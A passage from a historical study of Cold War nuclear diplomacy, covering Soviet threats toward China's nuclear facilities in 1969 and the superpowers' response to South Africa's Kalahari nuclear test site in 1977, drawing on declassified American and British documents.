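In 1969, while the superpowers were completing ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Soviet officials began asking Americans and others how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear plants. The treaty gave the Soviets no grounds for an attack, since China had not joined it. China already had nuclear weapons, but an attack might still destroy its small arsenal and the plants that supplied it.

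### From the Ussuri to Xinjiang

An 1860 treaty placed the border between Russia and China along the Ussuri River. Moscow held that the line ran along the Chinese bank, which made the river's islands Soviet. Beijing regarded the treaty as one of several that tsarist Russia had forced on a weak China. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the river that Russians call Damansky, and killed dozens of them.

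Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, a study for CNA, argues that Mao meant the ambush as a deterrent. The Soviet Union had been reinforcing the border, and after invading Czechoslovakia in 1968 it had claimed a right to intervene in other socialist states. Mao wanted to show that China would fight, but Soviet leaders concluded that China had become more aggressive. On 15 March the two sides fought again on Zhenbao with much larger forces. The Soviet side probably started this battle, and more clashes followed elsewhere along the border.

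The Soviet Union had doubled its conventional forces near the border in three years, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), an extract from the history of the American Pacific command. The command could not tell whether the buildup was a precaution or preparation for an attack on China's nuclear and missile plants. In August the CIA director, Richard Helms, told the National Security Council that the Soviets had increased their forces from 15 divisions to 30 and built three sites for missiles with a range of 500 miles.

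Moscow also kept offering to negotiate. According to Burr (2001), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, a collection of declassified American documents, the main obstacle in May was China's demand that the Soviet Union first acknowledge the old border treaties as "unequal". Meanwhile Soviet citizens with official connections began to talk about war. Secretary of State William Rogers later listed their remarks for President Nixon:

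- In late March or early April Kosygin's son-in-law, Gvishiani, and a Soviet professor, Artsimovich, reportedly said in Boston that their country would have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal.
- In June an editor at the government newspaper *Izvestia* asked an American diplomat in Moscow how Washington might react to a Soviet attack on China.
- At a conference of communist parties that month, according to Finnish communists, a Soviet leader said that his country could deal China "an immediate mortal blow" but thought it "un-Leninist" except in extreme self-defence.
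- In July a Soviet specialist on Asia asked a *Newsweek* journalist how ordinary Chinese would respond to a major attack.

Most of these reports were second-hand, and only the first mentioned nuclear weapons as the target. But American intelligence agencies took the possibility of a strike seriously. In a joint estimate of 12 August, they wrote that it was reasonable, for the first time, to ask whether a major Sino-Soviet war could break out soon. They saw "some chance" that Moscow might think it could hit China's nuclear and missile facilities without a long war. The next day, Soviet and Chinese troops fought one of their bloodiest battles of the year on the border of Xinjiang, in China's far west.

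### The lunch of 18 August

Boris Davydov was a second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington and, as Burr notes, a KGB officer under diplomatic cover. On 18 August he had lunch with William Stearman, a Vietnam expert in the State Department's intelligence bureau, and asked how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. According to Stearman's memorandum of the conversation, Davydov argued that an attack would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and discredit Mao so badly that his opponents in the army and the party might take over.

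Davydov's question was hard to interpret. He was junior and unlikely to know of any decision by the Soviet leadership, and congressional interns had asked him a few days earlier what Washington should do in a Sino-Soviet war, so he had reason to have thought about the subject. But no other Soviet official had argued the case to an American at such length. On 21 August the State Department asked several embassies to listen for similar questions.

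The embassies heard threatening talk but nothing quite like Davydov's question. In Tehran, the Soviet military attaché said that his country "would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons" if China attacked with major forces. At the United Nations, a Soviet official, Arkady Shevchenko, told an American diplomat that the Chinese were wrong to think Moscow would not use large nuclear weapons. But Mikhail Kapitsa of the Soviet foreign ministry told a Canadian journalist that a strike on Chinese nuclear targets was "unthinkable" and that the Western press had invented the idea.

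On 10 September, Rogers sent Nixon the record of the lunch, with an assessment that Davydov's remarks were "curiosities rather than signals". The State Department put the chance of a strike at well below 50 per cent. Its reasons resembled Robert Johnson's 1964 arguments against an American attack, and it added that Moscow probably did not feel ready for the all-out war that might follow. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed, writing in the margin of a staff paper that "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly".

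### Why Washington would not agree

Nixon had discussed the prospect with his advisers four days before the lunch, at a National Security Council meeting in San Clemente, California. He said that the Soviet Union now seemed more aggressive than China and might be developing a "knock them off now" policy. He doubted that allowing this was in America's long-term interest. He asked whether the world would be safer "with China down" or whether the United States should want to keep China strong.

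In his memoirs, Kissinger describes this meeting as the moment when Nixon declared that a Chinese defeat would be against American interests. The minutes are less definite, since Nixon called his questions rhetorical and made no decision. But earlier that month he had asked Pakistan's leader, Yahya Khan, to pass a friendly message to Beijing, which supports Kissinger's account. If China survived as an independent power, it would tie down Soviet divisions and give Washington leverage in bargaining with Moscow. Nixon also thought that Asian governments feared the Soviet Union more than China, though one of his officials told him the opposite.

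Kissinger's thinking owed much to Allen Whiting, a China scholar who briefed him at San Clemente and then wrote a report for the president overnight. Whiting feared that the Soviet deployments meant an early attack, perhaps on China's nuclear plants and perhaps with nuclear weapons. He also saw an opportunity, because a frightened China would need the United States to balance the Soviet Union. He recommended steps to deter a wider war and to convince Beijing that Washington was not conspiring against it.

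William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's White House staff, wrote on 28 August that a limited war between the Soviet Union and China was "by no means a disaster for the US". He thought it might bring an early settlement in Vietnam and even prove a "solution" to the problem of Chinese nuclear weapons. He did not believe the Soviet Union could conquer China, so he saw little danger to the balance of power in Asia. By contrast, the State Department's academic consultants, who met the following day, thought an attack would strengthen Mao and destabilise Asia and Europe.

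Kissinger praised Hyland's paper, and the journalist Patrick Tyler has argued that the administration was willing to accept a Soviet attack in return for help in Vietnam. Burr calls this thesis controversial, and the later record gives it little support. A month later, Kissinger recommended to Nixon a statement against a strike. Even silence was risky if Nixon wanted a relationship with China. Hyland had pointed out that if the Chinese learned that Moscow had mentioned a strike to Washington, they would dismiss the United States as a Soviet ally.

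Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, made the most prominent public statement in a speech to the American Political Science Association on 5 September. He said the United States would not exploit the quarrel between the two communist powers, but would be deeply concerned if it escalated into a massive breach of the peace. When Gromyko met Rogers in New York three weeks later, he welcomed the assurance that the United States would not exploit the quarrel, but added that other American actions made him suspect Washington did seek an advantage.

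Dobrynin privately asked Kissinger on 27 September whether he thought the Soviet Union was going to attack China. Kissinger answered that, as a historian, he thought the Soviets were considering it. Two days later he warned Nixon that Moscow might be using its questions to make China and others believe that the United States was being "consulted in secret" and would not mind an attack. He asked permission to have American diplomats deplore the reports of a planned strike. Nixon approved, but Kissinger apparently did not raise the matter with Richardson until 23 October, and Burr could not establish whether the instructions went out.

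Farley's blog post *1969 Sino-Soviet War* reports a story that circulates in China. According to the Chinese writer Liu Chenshan, Washington threatened the Soviet Union with a nuclear attack if it struck China. The American documents make this very doubtful. They show that in October Washington was arranging for its diplomats to "deplore" reports of a possible Soviet strike, and a government that had already threatened nuclear war is unlikely to have bothered with so mild a statement.

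### How Beijing learned of the questions

On 27 August Helms told the press that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a pre-emptive strike on China, and American newspapers carried the story the next day. Gerson considers this disclosure the turning point of the crisis. Chinese leaders had dismissed Soviet nuclear threats in March, but they now reasoned that Moscow would not raise such a plan with other governments unless it was serious, and that Washington would not publicise it unless it believed the reports. When the Soviets next proposed talks, Beijing agreed.

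Helms's briefing probably mattered, but Chinese leaders had begun to worry before it. In June, State Department analysts detected a "genuine fear" of attack behind China's war propaganda. By early August the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had told a Pakistani envoy that he feared a pre-emptive attack, and that China would respond with a war that would "know no boundaries". Mao approved a mobilisation order for the border regions on 28 August, too soon for that morning's American newspapers to have prompted it. The defeat in Xinjiang two weeks earlier and the Soviet forces across the border probably frightened Chinese leaders as much as the briefing did.

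Kosygin met Zhou at Beijing airport on 11 September. He was flying home from Hanoi and had already reached Soviet Central Asia when his plane turned back towards China. Kissinger forwarded a CIA analysis of the meeting to Nixon in *Kosygin's Mission to Peking*. It concluded that the initiative was probably Soviet. The analysts thought Kosygin had most likely come to tell the Chinese that they did not face imminent attack but could expect a strong response to further trouble on the border. The journey embarrassed him because the Chinese did not let him past the airport, and the CIA doubted that Moscow would have sent its premier merely to deliver an ultimatum.

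Within weeks the two governments agreed to hold border talks, and China dropped its demand about the unequal treaties. The CIA thought Beijing had "flinched". But Chinese leaders began to suspect that the talks would serve as cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October Mao and most of the central leadership had left the capital. On 18 October China put its small nuclear force on full alert, the only time it has done so. The talks opened that month without an attack, but they produced no conclusive settlement for more than a decade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023).

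The Soviet threats did not slow China's nuclear weapons programme, whatever they achieved on the border. On 22 September, eleven days after the airport meeting, China carried out its first underground nuclear test. According to a State Department note, Kissinger told Nixon that the real significance of the test was the technical progress it showed.

### Attack plan, threat or question

The evidence that Moscow seriously considered an attack consists of the build-up, American intelligence reports and later Soviet testimony. Shevchenko, who defected in 1978, wrote in his memoirs that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had wanted to remove the Chinese threat with a massive nuclear strike and that other leaders had resisted. Shevchenko was a diplomat and did not attend the meetings where Soviet leaders would have decided this. He also appears considerably less hawkish in 1969 in his memoirs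 than in the American record of his conversation. The Soviet general staff, facing a hostile nuclear neighbour, almost certainly had plans to strike its weapons, but no available document shows that the leadership decided to carry them out.

Gerson's explanation, that the Soviet leaders used the threat to force China into talks, fits more of the evidence. Moscow issued threats and invitations to talk together, and spread the threats through channels likely to leak, such as foreign communist parties, journalists and junior diplomats. The French foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, told Nixon in September that the Soviets wanted to "scare China stiff" and make it negotiate. The crisis eased once Beijing agreed to negotiate. Even the Soviet denials served this purpose, because they kept the subject under discussion, as Kissinger observed.

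Gerson calls the outcome a rare success for nuclear compellence, the use of nuclear threats to make an opponent do something rather than refrain from it. That is fair if the aim was to get China to negotiate. But the threats did not win Moscow a border settlement, and they frightened Chinese leaders so badly that the risk of an accidental war rose. They also gave Beijing a strong reason to seek better relations with Washington, which Moscow very much wanted to prevent.

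Davydov may also have been trying to find out what Americans thought, as he appeared to be. Their answer could also be useful for coercion. If the United States had said it would not object, Moscow could have threatened China more credibly and would have had one less reason not to attack. Burr leaves open whether the approach was part of a campaign of intimidation, a test of reactions to real plans, or both. Coercion seems the best explanation of the campaign as a whole, but it is less certain for the lunch, since nobody has published a Soviet document showing who told Davydov to ask.

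The two powers had exchanged roles since 1963, when Harriman asked Khrushchev about action against China. Kennedy sent his question to the top of the Soviet government through a trusted envoy, while the Soviet question came from an embassy secretary whose superiors could disown him. Kennedy had also hoped to stop China from getting a bomb, and by 1969 China had several. Both times, the power with worse relations with Beijing wanted its rival's consent, and the rival thought a strike would hurt it more than Chinese weapons would. Khrushchev wanted to protect his standing among communist parties, and Nixon did not want to help his main adversary attack a country that might become useful to the United States.

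### The American alert of October 1969

Between 13 and 30 October 1969, Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces around the world. Strategic bombers, aircraft carriers and missile submarines took part. The White House wanted Soviet intelligence, but not the public, to notice the operation, and did not explain its purpose even to General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Wheeler later complained that he could hardly judge whether the test had succeeded without knowing its objectives.

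State Department historians had full access to the classified files but found no definitive explanation for the 1969 US nuclear alert, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. They set out two possibilities. Nixon may have wanted Moscow to fear that he would use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, so that it would press Hanoi to make concessions. Or he may have wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China.

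Burr and Kimball (2015) make a strong case that the alert was about Vietnam. Nixon believed that an opponent who thought him capable of anything would back down, an idea known as the madman theory. In the spring he had ordered the navy to practise laying mines so that Hanoi would expect a blockade. He then warned North Vietnam of "measures of great consequence and force" unless it responded to his terms by 1 November. His staff prepared a plan, Duck Hook, to mine its ports and bomb its cities. In October he abandoned the plan and ordered the alert instead. During the alert American ships also shadowed Soviet merchant vessels bound for the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong, which is hard to explain if the alert was about China.

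The case that the alert was connected to China depends mostly on timing. The alert overlapped with China's own, and Kissinger had recently warned Nixon about a Soviet strike. In his memoirs Kissinger did not mention the alert directly, but wrote that the United States had "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against Chinese facilities. That phrase could refer to the alert or to diplomatic statements such as Richardson's speech. By 13 October Moscow and Beijing had agreed to negotiate, so the danger seemed to be receding when the alert began.

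Vietnam is therefore the better-documented explanation, though historians with the American files still cannot be certain. Nixon may have thought that a show of readiness would also make Moscow more careful about China, but no known document from the time records this. Either way, the signal seems to have failed, since the CIA reported on 27 October that it saw no sign of acute Soviet concern. Soviet officers who noticed the alert would have had to guess which of Washington's several disputes with Moscow it was about.

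### From a pact against provocation to a duty to consult

The Soviet Union brought up China again in the talks on limiting strategic missiles, which opened in November 1969. In Vienna in July 1970, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, made an informal proposal to his American counterpart, Gerard Smith. According to Smith's memoir *Doubletalk*, Semenov proposed that if the two powers discovered that a third nuclear power was planning a "provocative" action or attack, they would take joint steps to prevent it or, if they were too late, retaliate jointly against the guilty country.

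The idea responded to a real fear that a third country's missile might make one superpower believe the other had attacked, and so start a war neither wanted. But Semenov's formula went much further than a promise to check before retaliating, because it covered planned actions as well as attacks and let the two powers decide what counted as provocative. Britain and France were also third nuclear powers, but Moscow clearly had China in mind. On the scale of cooperation, Semenov was offering joint action, and more explicitly than Kennedy ever had to Khrushchev.

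Nixon and Kissinger rejected the proposal. Accepting it would have meant something close to an alliance against China while they were trying to open a channel to Beijing, and it would have alarmed the British and French. The two delegations kept the part that dealt with accidents. Under an agreement of 30 September 1971, each power promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. The agreement included no measures against a third country.

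Brezhnev tried another approach in 1972, after Nixon's visit to Beijing had shown how much Chinese–American relations had improved. He proposed a treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union would renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger was wary of the proposal because NATO relied on American nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and because a ban that protected only the two superpowers would leave each free to use nuclear weapons on anyone else, including China. He spent the next year weakening the draft with help from a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, and told the Chinese what Moscow was proposing.

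In May 1973 Kissinger visited Brezhnev at Zavidovo, a hunting lodge outside Moscow, to finish the text. According to Kissinger's memoirs, Brezhnev complained about the Chinese during a boar hunt and said that the Soviet Union could not passively accept their growing nuclear power and that something would have to be done. Kissinger took this as another request for American acquiescence and gave a noncommittal answer. The story is consistent with the Soviet proposals of the previous four years, but it comes from Kissinger, who had the most to gain from presenting himself as China's protector, and Brezhnev does not seem to have named any specific action.

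Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington on 22 June 1973. In its second article, each country agreed not to threaten or use force against the other, the other's allies or "other countries" in circumstances that may endanger international peace. A Soviet strike on China would have violated that commitment. Under the fourth article, they must consult urgently if relations between them, or between either of them and another country, seem to risk nuclear war. The agreement does not oblige them to act after consulting, and it leaves their obligations to allies and their right of self-defence intact.

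Chinese leaders disliked the agreement anyway, because it suggested that the two superpowers would settle other countries' crises between themselves. But Brezhnev had gained less than they feared. At San Clemente the day after the signing, he warned Nixon not to make a military arrangement with China, and no longer asked for American help against it.

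## The response to South Africa's Kalahari test site, 1977

In August 1977 Brezhnev again raised a third country's nuclear programme with an American president, this time South Africa's. He asked for diplomatic pressure, not for tolerance of an attack. Neither superpower had an alliance with South Africa to protect. The Soviet Union supported movements fighting apartheid, the system of racial segregation under which a white minority ruled the country. President Jimmy Carter had spoken in favour of majority rule that May, and he had made nonproliferation central to his election campaign (Pierce, 2023, *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew*, Esquire).

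But Carter also needed the South African prime minister, John Vorster, to push the white government of neighbouring Rhodesia towards a settlement and to withdraw his troops from Namibia, which South Africa controlled. Western diplomats opened a round of talks with Namibia's main liberation movement in the same week they learned of the test site. A complete break with Vorster over nuclear weapons would have put that diplomacy at risk.

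### An enrichment plant without inspectors

South Africa mines uranium, and in the 1970s it built a pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria. The plant spun a mixture of uranium hexafluoride and hydrogen through tubes at high speed, which moved the heavier molecules outwards and let operators draw off gas slightly richer in uranium-235. South Africa had not joined the NPT, so it did not have to open the plant to IAEA inspectors.

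American officials already had some suspicions. Warren Christopher (1977), the acting secretary of state, told Carter in a memorandum of 8 August that the Valindaba plant could produce enough highly enriched uranium for a small weapons programme. He also mentioned a December 1976 report of experiments in a building next to the plant. The experiments concerned criticality, the point at which a mass of fissile material sustains a chain reaction, and may have been related to weapons.

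France was supplying two power reactors for South Africa's civilian nuclear programme, and South Africa wanted American enriched uranium to run them, so both governments could threaten to withhold supplies. The Soviet Union had no such leverage because it sold South Africa no nuclear equipment and had no diplomatic relations with it.

### Brezhnev's message and the first replies

Around the start of August, a Soviet satellite found the test site at Vastrap in the Kalahari desert, south of the border with Botswana. South African engineers had drilled two shafts there, 750 feet deep. For an underground test, engineers lower the device down a shaft and fill in the space above it to contain the explosion. These details come from History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*, a summary of a Telegraph article based on British government files.

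Brezhnev wrote to Carter within days. According to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023), he asked the United States and other governments to make "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear-weapon state from emerging. Soviet diplomats made similar appeals to Britain, France and West Germany. In a letter of 8 August, Brezhnev asked the British prime minister, James Callaghan, to press South Africa to cancel its secret programme.

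Also on 8 August, the Soviet news agency TASS published the accusation. Christopher wrote to Carter that day that the United States had "no evidence" of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else. He said South Africa might be researching nuclear weapons, but nothing showed that it had decided to produce one or was ready to test. American diplomats asked the South African government about the accusation, and it replied that its nuclear energy programme was entirely peaceful.

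On 10 August Christopher sent the White House a draft answer to Brezhnev, titled *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*. Carter would have agreed that the two powers, as permanent members of the Security Council and parties to the NPT, shared "a special responsibility" to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. He would have repeated that Washington had no evidence, and asked for the site's coordinates, size, layout and exact nature so that American experts could judge for themselves. He would also have complained that Moscow had issued a press statement while raising so serious a matter. Washington had kept quiet in public about the sensitive cases it had brought to Moscow.

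American reconnaissance soon made most of these questions unnecessary. A few days after Brezhnev's message, it photographed a tower and other structures suitable for a nuclear test, according to *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, the news agency NZPA's version of a New York Times report from late August. By 13 August the State Department, which had earlier reported "no evidence", was calling it probable that South Africa had built an underground test site.

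### The plan of 13 August

Philip Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, set out a plan for Christopher that day. Farley, a State Department official who worked on nonproliferation, did not expect more information soon. He thought that waiting would make a test more likely and would let other governments take over the matter, perhaps by bringing it to the UN Security Council. He proposed that the United States:

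1. send its ambassador, William Bowdler, to warn the South African government on 15 August of the consequences of a test;
2. answer Moscow at the same time;
3. ask France to join in requesting an inspection of the site, if possible by 17 August, perhaps with Canada, Britain or observers from the IAEA;
4. go ahead without France if it refused or took more than two days to answer;
5. tell South Africa that refusing an inspection would leave Washington "no choice but to discontinue all nuclear cooperation";
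6. ask Israel not to associate itself with South Africa in the matter, and ask Britain, West Germany, Canada and Japan to hold off until the first results were in.

Farley wanted France involved because it was the main supplier of South Africa's nuclear power programme, so it could make the request much harder to refuse. Canada had no such commercial interest, so its presence would make the findings easier to believe. He also suggested considering an emergency meeting of the suppliers' group, the countries that coordinated their nuclear export rules. South Africa would have only a few days to reply, because with more time it might disguise the site.

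The inspection was mainly meant to test South Africa's reaction. Farley reasoned that if the government agreed to it, the site almost certainly had another purpose. He thought South Africa was highly unlikely to admit inspectors to a real test site. If it did, he thought Washington should insist that it dismantle the site, renounce testing, put all its nuclear plants under safeguards and join the NPT. He was also willing to let South Africa refuse inspection and dismantle the site without explaining its purpose, as long as it met the other conditions.

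On 14 August, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to the French foreign minister, Louis de Guiringaud, that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to avoid any immediate action in the coming week that might hinder efforts to prevent an explosion (State Department, *South African Nuclear Test Issue*, 1977). Moscow had asked the Western governments to act, and Washington was in effect asking for time to do so.

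### From inspection to assurances

Vance told Guiringaud that South Africa's talk of "peaceful purposes" reminded him of India, which had described its 1974 nuclear test as peaceful. He therefore wanted South Africa to confirm or deny that the test site existed, whatever its stated purpose. He asked France to take part in an inspection, and had already telephoned the British foreign secretary, David Owen, to tell him about the approach.

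Around 15 August, Carter privately told Brezhnev that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report. On 16 August, in a toast to the visiting Yugoslav president, Brezhnev said that a recent speech by Carter on Soviet relations contained positive statements. White House officials told the New York Times that the exchange over South Africa had helped to improve relations between the two governments, which had been quarrelling over the Soviet treatment of dissidents. The toast is weak evidence of this, especially since Brezhnev's remark was about Carter's speech, not South Africa.

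Bowdler meanwhile delivered Carter's warning to the South African foreign minister, Roelof "Pik" Botha. According to the Wilson Center, Bowdler told him that a nuclear explosion would have "most serious consequences" for relations between the two countries. A British Foreign Office note, summarised by an online archive as *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023), mentions a stormy meeting at which South African officials denied the charges. Britain planned to make parallel representations.

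By 20 August France had made its own démarche to South Africa, citing evidence from the United States, rather than wait for a joint inspection request. The British were more cautious and wanted to say only that the charges would be serious "if true". In another telegram titled *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (State Department, 1977), Vance replied to London that Britain had received the American interpretation of the photographs and so had evidence of its own. He also declined to pass French views to the British and suggested that the two governments talk directly. The Western governments were pressing South Africa separately for the same things.

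The plan to insist on an inspection lasted less than a week. On 19 August Washington told Bowdler's embassy that a visit by American experts before 21 August would be useful, but that he should not push South Africa into an "intransigent position" when there was so little time. The experts were ready to leave on a special flight if South Africa invited them. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977) contains the three assurances that Washington was now willing to accept instead:

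- South Africa had no nuclear explosives and did not intend to develop any, even for peaceful use;
- the Kalahari site was not for testing nuclear explosives;
- no nuclear explosive test of any kind would take place in South Africa.

The telegram added that South Africa could best calm the matter by announcing that it would join the NPT and accept safeguards on all its nuclear plants. But these were recommendations. Washington had threatened to end nuclear cooperation if South Africa refused an inspection, and it was no longer demanding one.

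To give the second assurance, South Africa had to deny something the American government believed to be true. Carter accepted this, writing on a memorandum from his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that "if they have to lie about what their plans were let them do so", because it would let them save face. His main aim was to prevent a test, and publicly denying plans for one would make it more embarrassing for South Africa to carry one out.

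Henry Richardson (1977), a member of Brzezinski's staff, was uneasy about the South African response. In *South African Nuclear Problem*, he told Brzezinski on 19 August that Brand Fourie, the senior official in the South African foreign ministry, had been suspiciously calm and in no hurry to contact his ministers. Richardson thought the South Africans were stalling, perhaps to clear the site of incriminating material or, less probably, to prepare an early explosion.

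South Africa answered over the next few days. Early on 22 August, the State Department told its ambassador in Tokyo in a telegram, *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), that it had received "interim partial assurances". A memorandum the department drafted for Carter later that day, also titled *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), reports that South Africa had accepted all three.

### The deadline in Lagos

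Washington was in a hurry largely because the UN-sponsored World Conference for Action against Apartheid was due to open in Lagos, Nigeria, on 22 August. American officials expected the conference to condemn South Africa severely whatever happened. They feared that without an answer on the test site, delegates would also demand much more extreme measures, and that African governments would then take those demands to the Security Council. There the United States, Britain and France would have had to choose between heavy sanctions, which might wreck the talks on Namibia and Rhodesia, and a veto, which would make them look as if they were protecting an apartheid bomb.

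The assurances gave the American delegation something to report in Lagos. On 23 August Carter announced them at a press conference in Washington. The South African Embassy in the US (1977) reported home that he also called on South Africa to stop any attempt to develop a nuclear explosive and to put its programme under international safeguards. Carter made the promises public so that breaking them would embarrass South Africa before many governments, not only the American one.

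In a cable of 26 August, the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) repeated all three assurances to its embassies and attached a speech that Vorster had given in Cape Town two days earlier. Vorster said in the speech that his government was still seriously considering the NPT and would discuss it with the United States. Another British note, *Pages 22-23 from FCO 452131* (2023), shows that the offer to talk came with conditions, as South Africa wanted to raise related complaints, including what it considered American discrimination in the supply of reactor fuel. South Africa had given all the assurances Washington asked for, but it had not allowed an inspection, accepted safeguards at Valindaba or set a date for joining the treaty.

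The government's tone at home was more defiant. About a week after Carter's press conference, the finance minister, Owen Horwood, told a party congress in Durban that if South Africa wanted to do other things with its nuclear potential, it would decide that for itself. Botha quickly repeated that the country stood by its assurances, and Horwood had to explain himself.

### Private messages and public accusations

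While Brezhnev was writing to Western leaders, TASS was alleging that the United States, other NATO countries and Israel were helping South Africa to develop nuclear weapons. Brezhnev also sent a message to the Lagos conference, and the Soviet Union had the United Nations (1977) circulate it. The accusations continued after Carter's press conference. On 24 August Moscow radio told Soviet listeners that the Western powers had been secretly helping South Africa's nuclear research and industry for about three decades.

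The charge was partly true and partly invented. Western countries had sold South Africa reactors, fuel and training, and some of that probably helped its weapons scientists. But American documents from August 1977 show that the test site surprised officials and that they then worked hard to stop a test, which suggests they had not knowingly helped the weapons programme.

British officials noticed that the Soviet charges came just before the Lagos conference and thought the timing would increase their effect. But a White House official told the New York Times that if the Soviet leaders had wanted only propaganda, they could have denounced South Africa in public and blamed the West without writing to Carter. Instead, they gave accurate information to the four governments with the most influence in Pretoria, two of which supplied South Africa's nuclear equipment.

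Both motives are plausible, and they were compatible. A South African bomb would have threatened African governments and movements friendly to Moscow, and it would have weakened a treaty that Soviet diplomats had spent years negotiating. If the Western governments stopped the test, the Soviet Union would get what it wanted without using its own influence, and if they did not, it could blame them before an African audience.

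The accusations also put useful pressure on Washington. Farley listed the expectations of the Soviet Union, allied governments and the Third World among his reasons for acting at once. The memorandum of 22 August warned that Moscow could watch the site for itself and that other governments might accuse the United States of complicity if it accepted South Africa's word too easily. But the publicity also made Washington want an answer before the conference, and South Africa could give three assurances much faster than it could arrange an inspection, even if it had been willing to.

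It is unclear whether Moscow held off for a week, as Washington had asked. TASS had published its charges before the request. On 22 August American officials still spoke of taking the test site to the Security Council as a possibility, so nobody had done it by then. The Soviet government may have held back for Carter's sake or to let the Lagos conference meet first.

The United States and the Soviet Union clearly exchanged information, then acted loosely in parallel. The White House told the New York Times that the Soviet Union had no part in the diplomacy with South Africa because it had no relations with Pretoria, and that US contacts with Moscow about the matter had stopped after several follow-up exchanges. The United States, Britain and France pressed South Africa directly, while the Soviet Union applied pressure through public accusations and through the Western governments. The two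 superpowers wanted the same result, but they did not agree on a common demand, deadline or penalty.

### What Washington knew, and how close the test was

According to the Telegraph, the Americans seem to have already had similar satellite pictures of the site and told Britain only after Brezhnev's letter. Christopher's memorandum of 8 August makes it unlikely that senior officials knew of the site, since he was writing secretly to his own president and had no obvious reason to mislead him. Two days later he drafted a reply asking Moscow where the site was. An American satellite may have photographed the area earlier without anyone recognising what the pictures showed, which would fit both accounts.

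An American intelligence official instead attributed the Soviet success to new high-resolution satellite cameras from the Carl Zeiss works in East Germany, which the Soviet Union had begun to use. American analysts had been watching Valindaba and the research next to it, and missed the test site. Once the Soviet tip had narrowed the search to part of a very large desert, they confirmed the site within days. It was the second time in this history that Moscow had been ahead of Washington on a nuclear test, after Dobrynin's warning about China in September 1964.

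Brezhnev said in his message that South Africa was finishing a weapon and preparing to test it. American officials were less sure. Farley could not tell whether a test was imminent, and the telegram to Tokyo reported no sign that it was. *Information Items* (Brzezinski, 1977), a daily summary for Carter, reported that analysts from several intelligence agencies assumed South Africa could test within weeks without further foreign help. They explicitly called this an assumption because they did not know how much enriched uranium the country had.

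South Africa did not have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, its scientists had built only a rudimentary device without a uranium core. The device was a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another to make a critical mass. Historians therefore think South Africa planned a dry run to test the mechanism without a nuclear explosion.

Moscow had correctly identified the test site but was wrong about the weapon. The State Department made a similar mistake, reasoning that South Africa was unlikely to have prepared a test site without a device that was ready or nearly ready. Still, South Africa could have used the shafts for a real test once Valindaba had produced the uranium, and none of the governments involved could know how soon that would be. If they had waited for proof of a finished bomb, they would have missed the best time to act.

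### What followed the assurances

American officials did not think the assurances were enough. In the memorandum of 22 August they pointed out that even joining the NPT would not open the Kalahari site to inspectors, because South Africa had declared no nuclear material there. Safeguards elsewhere could take eighteen months to begin, and in that time Valindaba could produce highly enriched uranium for South Africa to store near the site. They also worried that other governments might conclude they could build test sites, and even bombs, so long as they did not explode one.

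State Department analysts considered three explanations for South Africa's assurances, and Brzezinski passed on their analysis in another *Information Items* (1977) on 25 August. South Africa might have given in and dropped its weapons work, but the analysts doubted that such mild pressure could have achieved this. It might be stalling until it was ready to test. They thought it would most likely postpone a decision while it judged how strongly the West felt, and benefit from suspicion in the meantime. It could secretly store any devices it built, and its friends and enemies could not be certain whether it was a nuclear power.

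On 6 September Carter approved the next steps, which Brzezinski passed to Vance in *South Africa* (1977). Gerard Smith, the diplomat to whom Semenov had proposed joint action in 1970, was to urge South Africa to commit publicly to the NPT and to put Valindaba under IAEA safeguards straight away. The United States would keep watching the Kalahari site. It would supply low-enriched fuel for the two French reactors if South Africa met these conditions, but no highly enriched uranium at all for the time being. Carter also approved further approaches to Moscow and other capitals, and wanted the Nigerian government kept informed.

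The plan no longer required South Africa to dismantle the site, a demand Brzezinski had rejected as "too much to ask". Washington was now offering fuel in return for membership and inspection, so it had a reason not to cut off nuclear cooperation entirely, which would have left it little to offer. Mallaby's letter *South African Nuclear Intentions* (1977) records that British and American officials discussed the site again in September at a meeting of the suppliers' group. Vorster repeated his assurances in a letter to Carter in October. In November the Security Council imposed an arms embargo on South Africa, mainly because of repression inside the country.

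Smith asked about the site when he visited South Africa the following June. *Memorandum From the Ambassador at Large (Smith)* reports that a General Lemmer told the Americans the army used the site for secret activities unrelated to nuclear weapons. American technical experts studied this explanation and rejected it. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in South Africa* reports that they saw no clear sign of the activities Lemmer described, still found nuclear testing the best explanation, and were not sure he was talking about the same place.

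Western governments nevertheless continued to rely on persuasion. In July 1978 a British member of parliament asked whether the government would raise the test site at the United Nations as a threat to peace. The minister, Evan Luard, said no, because urging South Africa to sign the NPT and accept safeguards seemed more promising (Hansard, 1978). South Africa did neither until 1991.

### Six bombs and a treaty

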